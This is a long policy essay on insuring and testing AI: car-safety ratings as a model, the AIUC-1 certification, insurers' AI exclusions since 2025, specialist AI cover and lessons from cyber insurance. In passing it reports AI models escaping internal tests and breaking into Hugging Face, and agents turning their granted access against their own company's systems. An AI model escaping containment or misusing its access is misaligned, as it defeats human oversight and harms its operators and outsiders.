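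These tests suggest that standard tests of AI safeguards are possible if each has a clear pass mark. Without needing a general definition of safe AI, a tester could check whether an agent asks for approval before it moves money, or how quickly a person can stop it mid-task.

But the safeguard ratings lack the best feature of the crash ratings, a proven link to deaths. IIHS had evidence that drivers are more likely to notice several kinds of alert than one, but it could not compare the crash records of cars with good safeguards to those of other cars, because no system had earned a good rating.

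Separately, HLDI used claims data to study whether the automation itself prevents crashes. It found that Nissan Rogues with automatic braking and a collision warning had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding Nissan's partial automation brought no further reduction, and a study of BMWs gave a similar result. The claims didn't show whether the automation was on when the crash happened, so the many minor crashes elsewhere could have hidden a benefit on motorways.

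Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then looked at police reports from 17 states. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with partial automation had 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, and those with only automatic braking and a collision warning had 49 percent fewer. IIHS (2024) nevertheless concluded there was little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The automated Rogues' advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the automation, and it was greatest in the dark. Cicchino found that these Rogues were also more likely to have better headlights. The cars were five to 11 years old, and newer systems may do better.

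An AI insurer could easily make the mistake that Cicchino avoided. If certified AI agents were involved in fewer claims, certification might have reduced the claims, or careful companies might be more likely to get certified. The insurer would need to know a lot about each deployment to tell which.

In a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, Mercedes said it took the ratings very seriously, and Hyundai's Genesis brand said a new model would have a camera to watch the driver's face. Tesla did not reply. In January 2026, IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* still listed only the original 14 systems, including Tesla software from before a December 2023 recall. According to Kelley Blue Book's *45 Vehicles Win Top IIHS Safety Award*, IIHS plans to make driver monitoring a condition of its awards, which would give carmakers a stronger reason to improve it.

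Fully driverless cars have been easier to judge. In July 2026, IIHS reported that Waymo's cars had crash rates 68 percent lower than those of human drivers. IIHS could look directly at crashes because a driverless car performs one task and its worst failures are hard to miss. A general-purpose AI model performs many tasks and has no equivalent of the crash rate.

### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC-1 is probably the most direct attempt so far to connect an AI safety standard with insurance. AIUC, whose investors include a founder of Anthropic, launched it in July 2025. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared the idea to crash testing in an interview for *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). He argued that AI agents, like cars, need testing by organisations independent of their makers. The standard applies to AI agents, and its July 2026 version has 51 requirements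 in six areas.

| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Detect hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unauthorised use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs and plan for failures |
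| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or to make weapons of mass destruction |

Most of the requirements are for a policy, a record or a safeguard, so checking them is more like confirming that a car has airbags than crashing it. Six require testing by outsiders. Five of these tests must take place at least every three months. They cover harmful answers, off-topic answers, invented answers, the use of tools, and any other risks identified for that agent.

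A company that wants a certificate first decides which of its agents to submit. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the next steps. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps to close them. It then attacks the agent to see whether it will invent answers, leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, an outside auditor checks the evidence, and AIUC reviews everything and issues the certificate. Sigman, who works for Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says the certificate is valid for 12 months if the agent keeps up with its quarterly tests.

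AIUC writes the standard, helps customers prepare for the test, runs it, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares this with the way companies pay credit-rating agencies to rate them. Zeltser adds that the vendor chooses its own auditor and can define the agent narrowly, so the certificate may not cover the tools or data that a buyer will use.

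AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. How convincing this is depends on how much of each loss AIUC would pay. If another insurer paid most of the claims and AIUC mainly earned fees and commission, AIUC would have much less reason to be strict. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few testing companies could create false confidence across many customers at once.

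A partnership with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, may give the scheme more outside authority. Bramwell (2026) reported in October that the AICPA and AIUC would offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents (*AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA already governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how technology companies protect their customers' data. Accountants know how to check that a company follows its own procedures, but that doesn't make them good at judging whether an agent is safe.

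AIUC-1 is also weakest on the catastrophes that Trout most wants insurers to prevent. Its requirement on weapons of mass destruction is to "implement or document" guardrails, and Zeltser warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. The quarterly tests are much more useful for ordinary failures of a customer service agent. Nobody seems to have shown yet that certified agents cause fewer losses, though the standard launched in 2025 and there has been little time to gather evidence.

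### Other tests, and a crash lab for children's AI

Most other schemes test either a general model or one product built on it. The MLCommons benchmark tests general chat systems for 12 categories of hazard, so buyers can compare models before they have built anything. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, explains how to test a single application for five risks before it goes live, and how to decide what score is good enough for the application's setting.

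Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. According to BSI, the British standards organisation, a related standard published in 2025 sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. AIUC accredits its own auditors, so AIUC-1 lacks this outside check. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers the company's management of AI rather than what the AI does.

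The Youth AI Safety Institute has borrowed the most from the language of car safety. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit known for rating films and games for parents, launched it in 2026. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that the institute started with a budget of $20 million a year, close to what insurers have paid IIHS in an average year. It plans to test AI products that young people use by attacking them, publish guides for families, and write benchmarks that developers can use themselves.

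A laboratory that tests only for harm to children has an easier task, because it can concentrate on a few dangers, such as chatbots that encourage suicide or tell teenagers how to commit violence. It also doesn't need to balance a child's safety against a bank's need for good software. But a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old need different things from a chatbot, so a single rating for both would be hard to interpret.

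The institute is funded very differently from IIHS. Its backers include Anthropic, Pinterest, the OpenAI Foundation, the Walton Family Foundation and other philanthropists. Common Sense says funders have no say in the research. That is an important protection, but a developer could still decline to renew its grant after a bad result. The best evidence of independence would be if the institute rated a backer's product harshly and that backer still funded it for another year.

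### Testing models that outsiders can't buy

IIHS can buy almost any car it wants to test from a dealer, and the carmaker can't stop it. An AI institute can similarly pay for a public chatbot and ask it questions. But this doesn't let the institute look inside the model, and the developer can change the model or close the account.

The strongest models may not be on sale. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. There are good reasons to restrict such a model, but doing so also keeps out testers Anthropic has not approved. Governments can also limit access. CSIS reports that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

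Different tests need different kinds of access. An ordinary account is enough to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. To find out what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards, a tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off. Judging whether a developer can contain its models during research requires access inside the company. The models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from one of OpenAI's internal tests, so no test of the company's public products would have revealed the weakness.

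Developers sometimes let outsiders test their models before release. METR, for example, has done this for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal. But a tester that needs a developer's permission has a reason not to offend it. AIUC has a similar problem, because it gets access by testing its own customers. An insurer could require access as a condition of cover, though only from developers that wanted its cover, and a government could require it by law. Either would be closer to the freedom that IIHS gets by buying the cars it tests.

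### Who would act on a rating?

Parents are probably the AI users who most resemble car buyers. They care about the danger, they have a few well-known products to choose from, and many already trust Common Sense, which says its platforms have 150 million users a month. But they may have less control than car buyers, since a teenager can open a free chatbot without asking.

Companies have more power to insist on a rating. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI adoption because they worried about errors. A trustworthy rating would be valuable to them. Sigman says corporate buyers increasingly ask AI vendors for evidence of good governance, though Schellman earns money from supplying it. Zeltser, more cautiously, says a vendor's clearest reason to get AIUC-1 would be that its buyers ask for it.

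Duong and Scott found that an IIHS award raised demand for a car by about 11 percent. Nobody seems to have measured whether a good safety rating raises demand for an AI model, or how much capability customers would give up for a better rating. A bank might choose a slightly less capable model with a much better safety record. It might also choose the more capable one and add its own safeguards, which could be sensible.

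A rating could have more influence if other organisations used it. Consumer Reports, which scores cars for American buyers, said it would take the IIHS automation ratings into account. Trout and colleagues want insurers to consider which standards a customer has met, and governments to recognise good private standards when they buy AI. Insurers and governments can read a technical report, so the rating need not be simple enough for car buyers.

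An IIHS rating exposes the worst products better than a certificate does, because IIHS publishes poor grades whether or not the carmaker wanted the test. Companies apply for AIUC-1, so a buyer can see that a product has passed but can't tell whether an uncertified product failed or was never submitted. An institute that wanted to pressure developers the way IIHS pressures carmakers would have to rate them without their consent.

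Buyers have little reason to act on dangers to outsiders, such as the Hugging Face breach, so a rating of how well developers contain their models would need backing from insurers or governments.

### One grade or several?

A single grade is easy to use, but it depends on how the tester weighs different results. The IIHS automation ratings show how much this can matter. The table compares GM's Super Cruise with a Ford system that combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car ahead.

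| What IIHS rated | GM Super Cruise | Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Poor | Acceptable |
| Attention reminders | Good | Good |
| Emergency procedures | Good | Marginal |
| Lane changes | Poor | Good |
| Restarting after a stop | Acceptable | Good |
| Shared steering | Poor | Good |
| Seat belt and other safety features | Good | Poor |
| **Overall** | **Marginal** | **Poor** |

If each good grade earned 3 points, acceptable 2, marginal 1 and poor 0, Ford would have 15 points and GM 11. Yet GM got the better overall rating because IIHS gives some areas more weight. That weighting may well be right, since a car that keeps going when its driver has collapsed is more dangerous than one that changes lanes without the driver's approval. But IIHS has to rely on judgement to set the weights until crash data show how much each safeguard matters.

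An overall grade for general-purpose AI would need many more such judgements. A clinic cares about wrong doses and leaked records, while a software company cares more about an agent deleting a database. Any fixed weighting of these risks would mislead one of them. Developers would also have an incentive to improve whatever raised the grade with the least effort.

A narrow test avoids much of this. For the clinic's chatbot, a tester could collect real questions from patients, remove their names, and have several doctors agree on which answers would be dangerous. The tester could then measure how often the chatbot gives such an answer, with and without the nurse who checks its work. The test would not measure how the model behaves in other settings, such as a bank, but other clinics could use it, and their insurers could eventually compare the scores with claims.

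Some dangers depend more on the model and its developer than on any one customer. A model that would help a stranger plan a cyberattack, or that can escape from a closed test, could affect anyone, including people who never use it. A common test for each of these dangers makes more sense than separate tests by thousands of deployers. The results could be published alongside those of narrower tests without being averaged into them. IIHS publishes separate results for front and side crashes, though it also combines them for its awards.

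## What have insurers' AI exclusions since 2025 changed?

An insurer gains little from even a good safety test if it doesn't pay for the harm the test could prevent. Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered AI losses without mentioning them ("silent cover"). Since 2025, dozens of American insurers have sought the right to exclude those losses. Meanwhile, a few specialists have begun selling policies that explicitly include them ("affirmative cover").

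### How the exclusions spread

An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy. Insurers often add a new one through an endorsement, a separate form that changes the existing policy. A company can therefore renew what looks like last year's policy and lose cover without noticing.

Most American insurers base their general liability policies, which protect businesses against claims from outsiders, on standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In July 2025, ISO published forms that exclude generative AI, for use from January 2026. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers began filing them with state regulators a month later and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February 2026.

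W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion of its own in 2025. It removes cover for claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Berkley could therefore refuse a claim because the person suing had blamed AI, even if nobody had used any. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Berkley designed the exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. The exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to spot AI content that somebody else produced, so a consultant could lose cover after relying on a client's report without realising that AI had written part of it.

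On 23 November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. AIG told the newspaper it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. ISO's forms took effect in January 2026. On 23 April 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusion requests filed by subsidiaries of large insurers. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

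Insurers then turned to AI agents. By August, some had added exclusions for "autonomous decision-making systems" or "algorithmic processes" to renewals of cyber, professional and general liability policies, according to Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026). The term "algorithmic processes" is broad enough that, read literally, it could include a spreadsheet.

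Cyber insurers have a different problem with agents, because their policies usually assume that a person attacked the customer's computers. If a company's own agent uses the access it was given to shut down the company's systems, it is unclear whether a hack has occurred. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) lists MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the insurers reviewing their wording after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests.

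### What the standard forms remove

The three ISO forms are optional, and they differ in what they remove.

| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

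Personal and advertising injury includes defamation, invasion of privacy and copying somebody's work in an advertisement.

All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code. The definition appears in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big “I”, the trade association for independent insurance agents. Chatbots, image generators and coding agents clearly fit. A fraud-detection model that returns only a risk score is a harder case, since a score might count as a response.

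The definition doesn't depend on who built the model, and the forms set no minimum for how much AI must have contributed to the loss. Rosanes gives the example of a contractor who uses AI only for one cost estimate. If the estimate contributed to a later claim, the insurer could argue that the claim arose out of generative AI.

It is unclear how far courts will let insurers take this argument. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that there had been no leading case on the new exclusions. Leung and colleagues judged that the ISO forms plainly exclude only three of their 55 AI threats, while a Berkley exclusion plainly excludes 39. They warned that a broad reading of "arising out of" would exclude far more than three.

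### One chatbot, two claims

Suppose a hardware shop has a general liability policy with a $1 million limit. Its chatbot tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the fumes damage the customer's lungs. The customer wins $400,000 in court, and the shop's legal defence costs $100,000. The chatbot also tells shoppers, falsely, that a rival shop sells counterfeit tools. The rival wins $150,000 for defamation, and defending that claim costs the shop $50,000.

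The table shows who would pay if the policy has no other relevant exclusion and a court applies the AI forms as written.

| Claim | No AI form | With CG 40 48 | With CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured customer | Insurer pays $500,000 | Insurer pays $500,000 | Shop pays $500,000 |
| Defamed rival | Insurer pays $200,000 | Shop pays $200,000 | Shop pays $200,000 |

CG 35 08 wouldn't change either result, because it belongs to a different kind of policy. If the shop couldn't pay, the customer or the rival would bear the loss.

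Without either exclusion, the insurer could lose $700,000, so it has a good reason to ask how the shop tests its chatbot. With CG 40 47, the insurer saves nothing if the shop tests the chatbot well. With CG 40 48, it still has a reason to care about dangerous advice but not about defamation. If the aim is safety, dangerous advice is probably the better of the two to keep covered.

Other policies still cover AI losses but cap the payout at a small part of the usual limit, according to CSIS. If the shop's policy paid no more than $50,000 for AI losses, its insurer would keep some financial interest in the chatbot, though much less than before. Insurers are also narrowing the definitions in their basic policies, according to the law firm Fenwick, so a customer who looks only for a form with "AI" in the title may miss a reduction in cover.

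### How many policies exclude AI?

Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain an AI exclusion. An American insurer usually has to file a new form with each state's regulator, which gives it the option of using the form later. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls such a filing a "back-pocket tool". Underwriters may add the exclusion only to the policies of the customers that worry them most, or may not use it at all.

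The best available count comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes reports that the company found 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026. Of these, 2,369 (58 percent) were already in force, meaning that the insurer may use the form in that state. One insurer that filed the same form in 40 states could account for 40 records. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), cites the same 2,369 records, but they can't support its headline because they don't show how many policies include the exclusion.

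Insuraviews, a company that analyses filings, put the approval rate at a little over 41 percent in the first months of 2026, about half the rate that The Information reported. The two may have counted different filings. Insuraviews also found that regulators had rejected less than 1 percent, so most of the remaining filings were probably still waiting for a decision or didn't need one. Both sources' figures suggest that regulators rarely reject filings. When they did, they objected to overly broad wording, missing definitions of AI, clauses that freed the insurer from defending its customer in court, or conflicts with state AI laws.

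There is less evidence of how widely insurers use the exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The broker Gallagher says they have started to appear in general liability policies, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' wording was still silent on AI. By December, Lyons (2026) wrote in *Arising Out of AI?* that silent cover was ending and expected a new round of disputes over what the exclusions mean.

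Silent cover is therefore probably shrinking but still common. The filings show that many insurers can now withdraw it quickly, perhaps after one expensive court case.

Insurers seem to be excluding the largest losses first. Insuraviews found that about 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a customer's main policy has reached its limit. If the hardware shop's chatbot caused $5 million of injuries, its main insurer might still pay the first $1 million while the excess insurer paid nothing. No insurer would then have a financial reason to care whether the accident cost $1 million or $5 million.

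### The reasons insurers give

In a filing in Illinois, AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and predicted more events that could lead to claims. Mosaic, which sells AI cover, told the *Financial Times* that insurers see AI as too much of a black box. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted by CSIS, said in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks, so they may be covering losses they didn't intend to cover.

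Lyons adds that one AI fault can lead to thousands of claims, for example if a badly calibrated inspection system passes a whole run of defective products before anyone notices.

Lam argues that exclusions keep insurance available. If an insurer couldn't exclude a risk that nobody knows how to price, it might refuse the customer altogether. This is a reasonable defence of excluding AI from a hardware shop's policy, since the shop mostly needs cover for claims from customers who slip on a wet floor. It is weaker for a company whose main product is a chatbot, because the exclusion would leave little of its risk insured.

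Insurers and their lawyers also point to the growth in lawsuits. American cases involving generative AI rose by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, and by 137 percent in the last year alone. Insurance Journal credits these numbers to a study by Gallagher, but according to CSIS, the data came from Testudo, which sells insurance against such lawsuits and benefits when companies worry about them. The recent growth is still plausible, because Wolfe Research's separate estimate of consumer AI lawsuits also more than doubled in 2025.

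More AI lawsuits do not necessarily mean more insured losses. McMullin says most AI cases so far have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. Many of these have little to do with the injuries and property damage that CG 40 47 excludes. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers prefer broad cover because it is easier to sell, but Doyle's remark is consistent with the small number of known payouts. Insurers are excluding AI mainly because of losses they expect.

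### Insurers that sell AI cover

While general insurers prepare to withdraw, specialists are selling policies that explicitly cover AI. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties the cover to an audit against its AIUC-1 standard. In April 2025, Armilla launched a liability policy, backed by Lloyd's insurers, that covers false answers among other failures. It raised the policy's limit to $25 million in January 2026. Munich Re's small-business insurer, HSB, began selling AI liability cover in March 2026.

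Testudo started underwriting in January 2026 and designed its policy for companies that use AI from outside vendors. It covers injuries, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement, leaked data and financial losses from AI errors, so it would cover both of the hardware shop's claims. Before the launch, it planned to turn away AI developers and companies that customise foundation models. It also promised customers no "invasive, time-consuming audits".

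Much of this cover comes from London. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Lloyd's insurers back both Armilla and Testudo. Beazley, another London insurer, asks customers structured questions about how they govern AI before covering them. These companies have moved towards explicit cover, but they are a small part of the British market, and their choices are weak evidence of what the rest will do.

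Customers seem to want AI cover. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90 percent said they needed cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. These answers may overstate demand, because saying you would pay is easier than paying, especially while an existing policy may still cover AI at no extra charge.

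The comparison by Leung and colleagues gives a rough map of the whole market. Pairing their 55 threats with 26 products and exclusions gave 1,430 combinations, and they found a public position, or at least an arguable one, in 461 of them:

- 243 (53 percent) were affirmative, meaning that the seller publicly claimed to cover the threat.
- 127 (28 percent) were silent, so cover would depend on disputed wording.
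- 91 (20 percent) were excluded.

This doesn't mean that more than half of AI risk is insurable today. Leung and colleagues relied mostly on marketing material and public filings, because policy wording is rarely public, and they call the affirmative share an upper bound. They also chose 14 affirmative products and only six exclusions, and gave each the same weight. AIUC's policy accounts for 44 affirmative combinations and the ISO forms account for three exclusions, although far more companies could have an ISO form than an AIUC policy.

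The study is more useful for comparing threats. Insurers say eight products cover false answers and nine cover intellectual property infringement. They don't say that any product covers losses from employees who use AI tools without permission, and several exclusions would rule out coverage for these losses.

CSIS reproduces a much gloomier table from Jia and colleagues at the Geneva Association, which compares 14 AI risks with eight standard kinds of business insurance. Coverage is available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90. The table dates from October 2025, before the ISO forms took effect, although CSIS presents it as showing insurers' retreat. Many of the exclusions are probably for losses that the policy never covered. An employment policy, for instance, wouldn't pay for patent infringement whether or not AI was involved.

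### Who would still pay for testing?

Exclusions weaken the motive that leads car insurers to fund IIHS, even if every insurer agrees that AI testing works.

Exclusions can weaken insurers' financial reason to fund AI testing even if the harm to the public stays the same. Suppose insurers together expect to pay $1 billion a year for AI losses under ordinary business policies, and a joint testing institute would cost them $23 million a year, about as much as IIHS receives from its members. The institute would pay for itself by preventing 2.3 percent of those losses. If exclusions removed 90 percent of the losses from the policies, it would have to prevent 23 percent of the remaining $100 million. If they removed 98 percent, insurers would expect to pay only $20 million, and the institute would cost them more than it could save.

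Exclusions would also reduce what insurers learn. When an insurer pays a claim, it has to find out what happened and how much the damage cost. If it can refuse the claim because a chatbot was involved, it doesn't need to find out which model the chatbot used or why it failed. An AI version of HLDI would then have fewer claims to pool and would be missing many of the larger ones.

But insurers can't easily remove AI from everything they cover. Cyber policies can still cover security breaches that involve AI, and employment policies can still cover discrimination by AI hiring tools. AI can also contribute to ordinary losses, such as a fire caused by a faulty machine that AI helped design. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argues that AI often changes an existing risk and that insurers will find AI "impossible to unbundle" from the other causes of a loss.

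This leaves some insurers, particularly cyber insurers, with a reason to pay for tests. They would want to know how easily an outsider can hijack an agent or whether a model helps criminals break into networks. They would be less interested in whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. An institute they funded would probably test mostly for the losses they still cover.

The specialists also have a financial interest in safety, and AIUC already tests its customers' agents. But they are a small group to fund a shared institute, and several market their own assessments as an advantage over rivals. Testudo planned not to insure developers, so it would mostly encourage safety at companies that use foundation models, and those companies can't fix the models.

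### Could exclusions make companies more careful?

Riedenstein (2025) argues the opposite in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, saying that companies that have lost their cover have a clear reason to adopt better safeguards because they must pay for their own AI accidents. Some advisers already tell companies to keep people in charge of important decisions, maintain a list of their AI systems and have outsiders test them for bias. Riedenstein expects AI adoption to slow at first, then recover as clear safety standards reassure both companies and insurers.

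Sound theory supports this argument, because insurance creates moral hazard and an exclusion removes it. The hardware shop would probably check its chatbot more carefully if it knew that a bad answer could cost it $500,000. A vendor whose corporate customers demand proof of insurance might also have to buy a specialist policy and adopt the safeguards it requires.

The argument assumes that companies know they have lost cover. A company that wrongly thinks it is still insured has no extra reason to be careful. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to underwriters, says many companies don't know (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) likewise reports that most brokers' clients haven't checked whether they are covered. Brokers have been urging them to check (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading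 through commercial policies*). Kenneally and the brokers all have something to sell to a worried company, but it is easy to believe that a shopkeeper hasn't read every form in a renewal.

Companies that do know may still be unable to do much. The hardware shop can restrict what its chatbot discusses, but it can't retrain the model, and its contract will probably stop it from recovering much from the developer. A small company may also decide that a large claim would bankrupt it anyway. Riedenstein's evidence is mostly advice to companies, which shows what they could do rather than what they have done.

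The current exclusions also don't reward care. CG 40 47 excludes the same losses whether a shop tests its chatbot every week or has never tested it, even though the careful shop should have fewer accidents. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues that insurers should use cover to encourage good practice instead of excluding AI. CSIS similarly criticizes this approach as "regulating by withdrawal".

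The stronger argument for exclusions is that they can create a market for specialist cover. Few companies will pay separately for AI cover while their general policy includes it silently at no extra charge. Once the general insurer has excluded AI, a specialist can charge a price that reflects the risk and offer a discount to customers that test their systems. McMullin thinks some general insurers will hesitate to exclude something their customers use every day, and may charge more to cover it instead. Cyber insurance followed a similar path from silent cover to exclusions and separate policies.

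The transition is riskier for AI than it was for cyber because replacement cover is scarcer. Rosanes reports that standalone cyber policies were already on sale when ISO dealt with cyber losses in its general liability forms. For generative AI, Trades Coverage found no replacement from an admitted insurer, meaning one that a state has licensed and whose policy forms it supervises. Existing specialist policies have low limits and strict rules about who can buy them. Many companies could therefore spend years with neither silent nor express cover.

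Insuraviews expects some exclusions to remove cover for all AI losses and others to restore cover for AI that the customer has disclosed and an outsider can audit. Under the second kind, the hardware shop would have a reason to take a standard chatbot test if passing restored its $1 million of cover, and its insurer would have a reason to make sure the test predicted claims. Insurers that offered the same terms might then want to share the cost of developing the test.

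This is still a forecast. CSIS wants the association of state insurance regulators to bring federal and state officials together before the first exclusions become fixed in a second generation of policy forms. Since regulators already reject some exclusions as too broad, they could ask an insurer that wants to exclude AI to offer conditional cover as well. But the insurer might set conditions that hardly anyone could meet, or charge so much that few customers would buy the cover.

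## Did cyber insurance make companies more secure?

Cyber insurance is the closest thing to a trial run for AI insurance. It pays companies for losses from hacking, including data theft and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. When insurers began selling it in the late 1990s, they had almost no claims to learn from, the technology was changing quickly, and their customers relied on the same few operating systems.

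Cyber insurance raised the same hopes as AI insurance. In 2001, the security expert Bruce Schneier imagined insurers giving discounts to companies that replaced an insecure Windows system with a secure version of Linux, according to Woods and Moore in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the market grow. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which protections worked and to reward customers that adopted them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers mostly didn't do this and that AI insurance will probably go the same way.

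### How insurers gave up their audits

Early cyber insurers could only guess what to charge. Ty Sagalow of AIG treated an attack that took a company offline like a fire that stopped it from doing business, then asked technology executives how often such attacks might happen. *A History of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods and Wolff, 2024) reports that Sagalow later called the result "a complete guess".

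These insurers nevertheless did much of what supporters of AI insurance now want. AIG gave a 25 percent discount to customers that passed an outside security audit. The broker InsureTrust sent auditors to test its clients' networks and told them how to rebuild those networks. One insurer estimated in 2000 that the best insurers spent up to 30 cents of each premium dollar helping customers avoid losses.

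The market changed after California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their data. By 2007, more than half of American states had similar laws, and customers who learned of a breach could sue. General insurers fought in court to keep these losses out of ordinary policies, and separate cyber policies became a standard product.

Cyber insurance policies were very profitable. Insurers usually aim to spend 40 to 60 percent of premiums on claims (the loss ratio). In 2018, the median loss ratio among the largest American cyber insurers was only 23.4 percent. These profits attracted more insurers, and customers could choose the ones with the shortest questionnaires and the fewest security requirements. Most insurers stopped doing detailed audits.

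Ransomware then made cyber insurance much less profitable. Thieves seeking payment card numbers had mostly attacked large companies, but ransomware gangs attacked companies of every size. The table shows six insurers' loss ratios, from figures that Woods and Wolff collected.

| Insurer | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | 36% | 55% | 101% | 131% | 48% |
| AXA | 57% | 66% | 98% | 87% | 66% |
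| Beazley | 8% | 22% | 48% | 39% | 20% |
| Chubb | 29% | 28% | 61% | 77% | 54% |
| Hartford | 16% | 32% | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| Travelers | 23% | 32% | 86% | 73% | 35% |

The median loss ratio among the largest insurers reached 76.9 percent in 2021 and fell to about 51 percent in 2022. That fall is weak evidence of better security, because loss ratios also fall when insurers raise their prices. A 50 percent price rise could have caused the whole fall even if criminals had done just as much damage, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled in these years.

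### The evidence that insurers failed

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers help companies cover the cost of attacks and avoid lawsuits but do little to prevent attacks. The evidence is stronger for some of their claims than for others.

The best-supported claim is that most insurers barely looked at their customers' security. Woods and Moore cite a study of 235 documents that insurers filed with American regulators. It found that 45 percent of the pricing formulas did not include security, and that application forms collected only "very rudimentary information" about a customer's technology. Insurers mostly set prices by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay about the same. The filings are strong evidence because they record the formulas themselves. But the policies date from 2007 to 2017, before the worst of the ransomware attacks, and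 an underwriter may know things about a customer that the formula leaves out.

Companies could easily give misleading answers to the questionnaires insurers used. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

Competition explains part of this. Woods and Moore interviewed nine underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Several assessed large customers through meetings or phone calls, and some of their questions went unanswered. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating broad cover with few conditions than by finding a cheaper policy with strict ones. Nine interviews can't show how common these practices were across the market, but other researchers describe the same pattern, and it fits the falling prices that Woods and Moore report.

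Insurers also rarely punished carelessness. In one well-known case, an insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System because Cottage had left factory settings in place and used software too old to update, despite saying otherwise in its application. Many people in the industry thought Cottage should have negotiated those conditions out of its policy. Most security measures cost far more than they saved in premiums, so discounts gave companies little reason to adopt them, as Woods and Moore point out.

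Insurers also had poor data. Companies had to report stolen personal data but usually not ransomware or other attacks, and each insurer kept its claims data private. Underwriters learned less than one might expect even from highly public attacks. In a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, only 15 percent said that attacks such as WannaCry had affected underwriting moderately or significantly, and 45 percent said they had no effect.

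### Lawyers and ransoms

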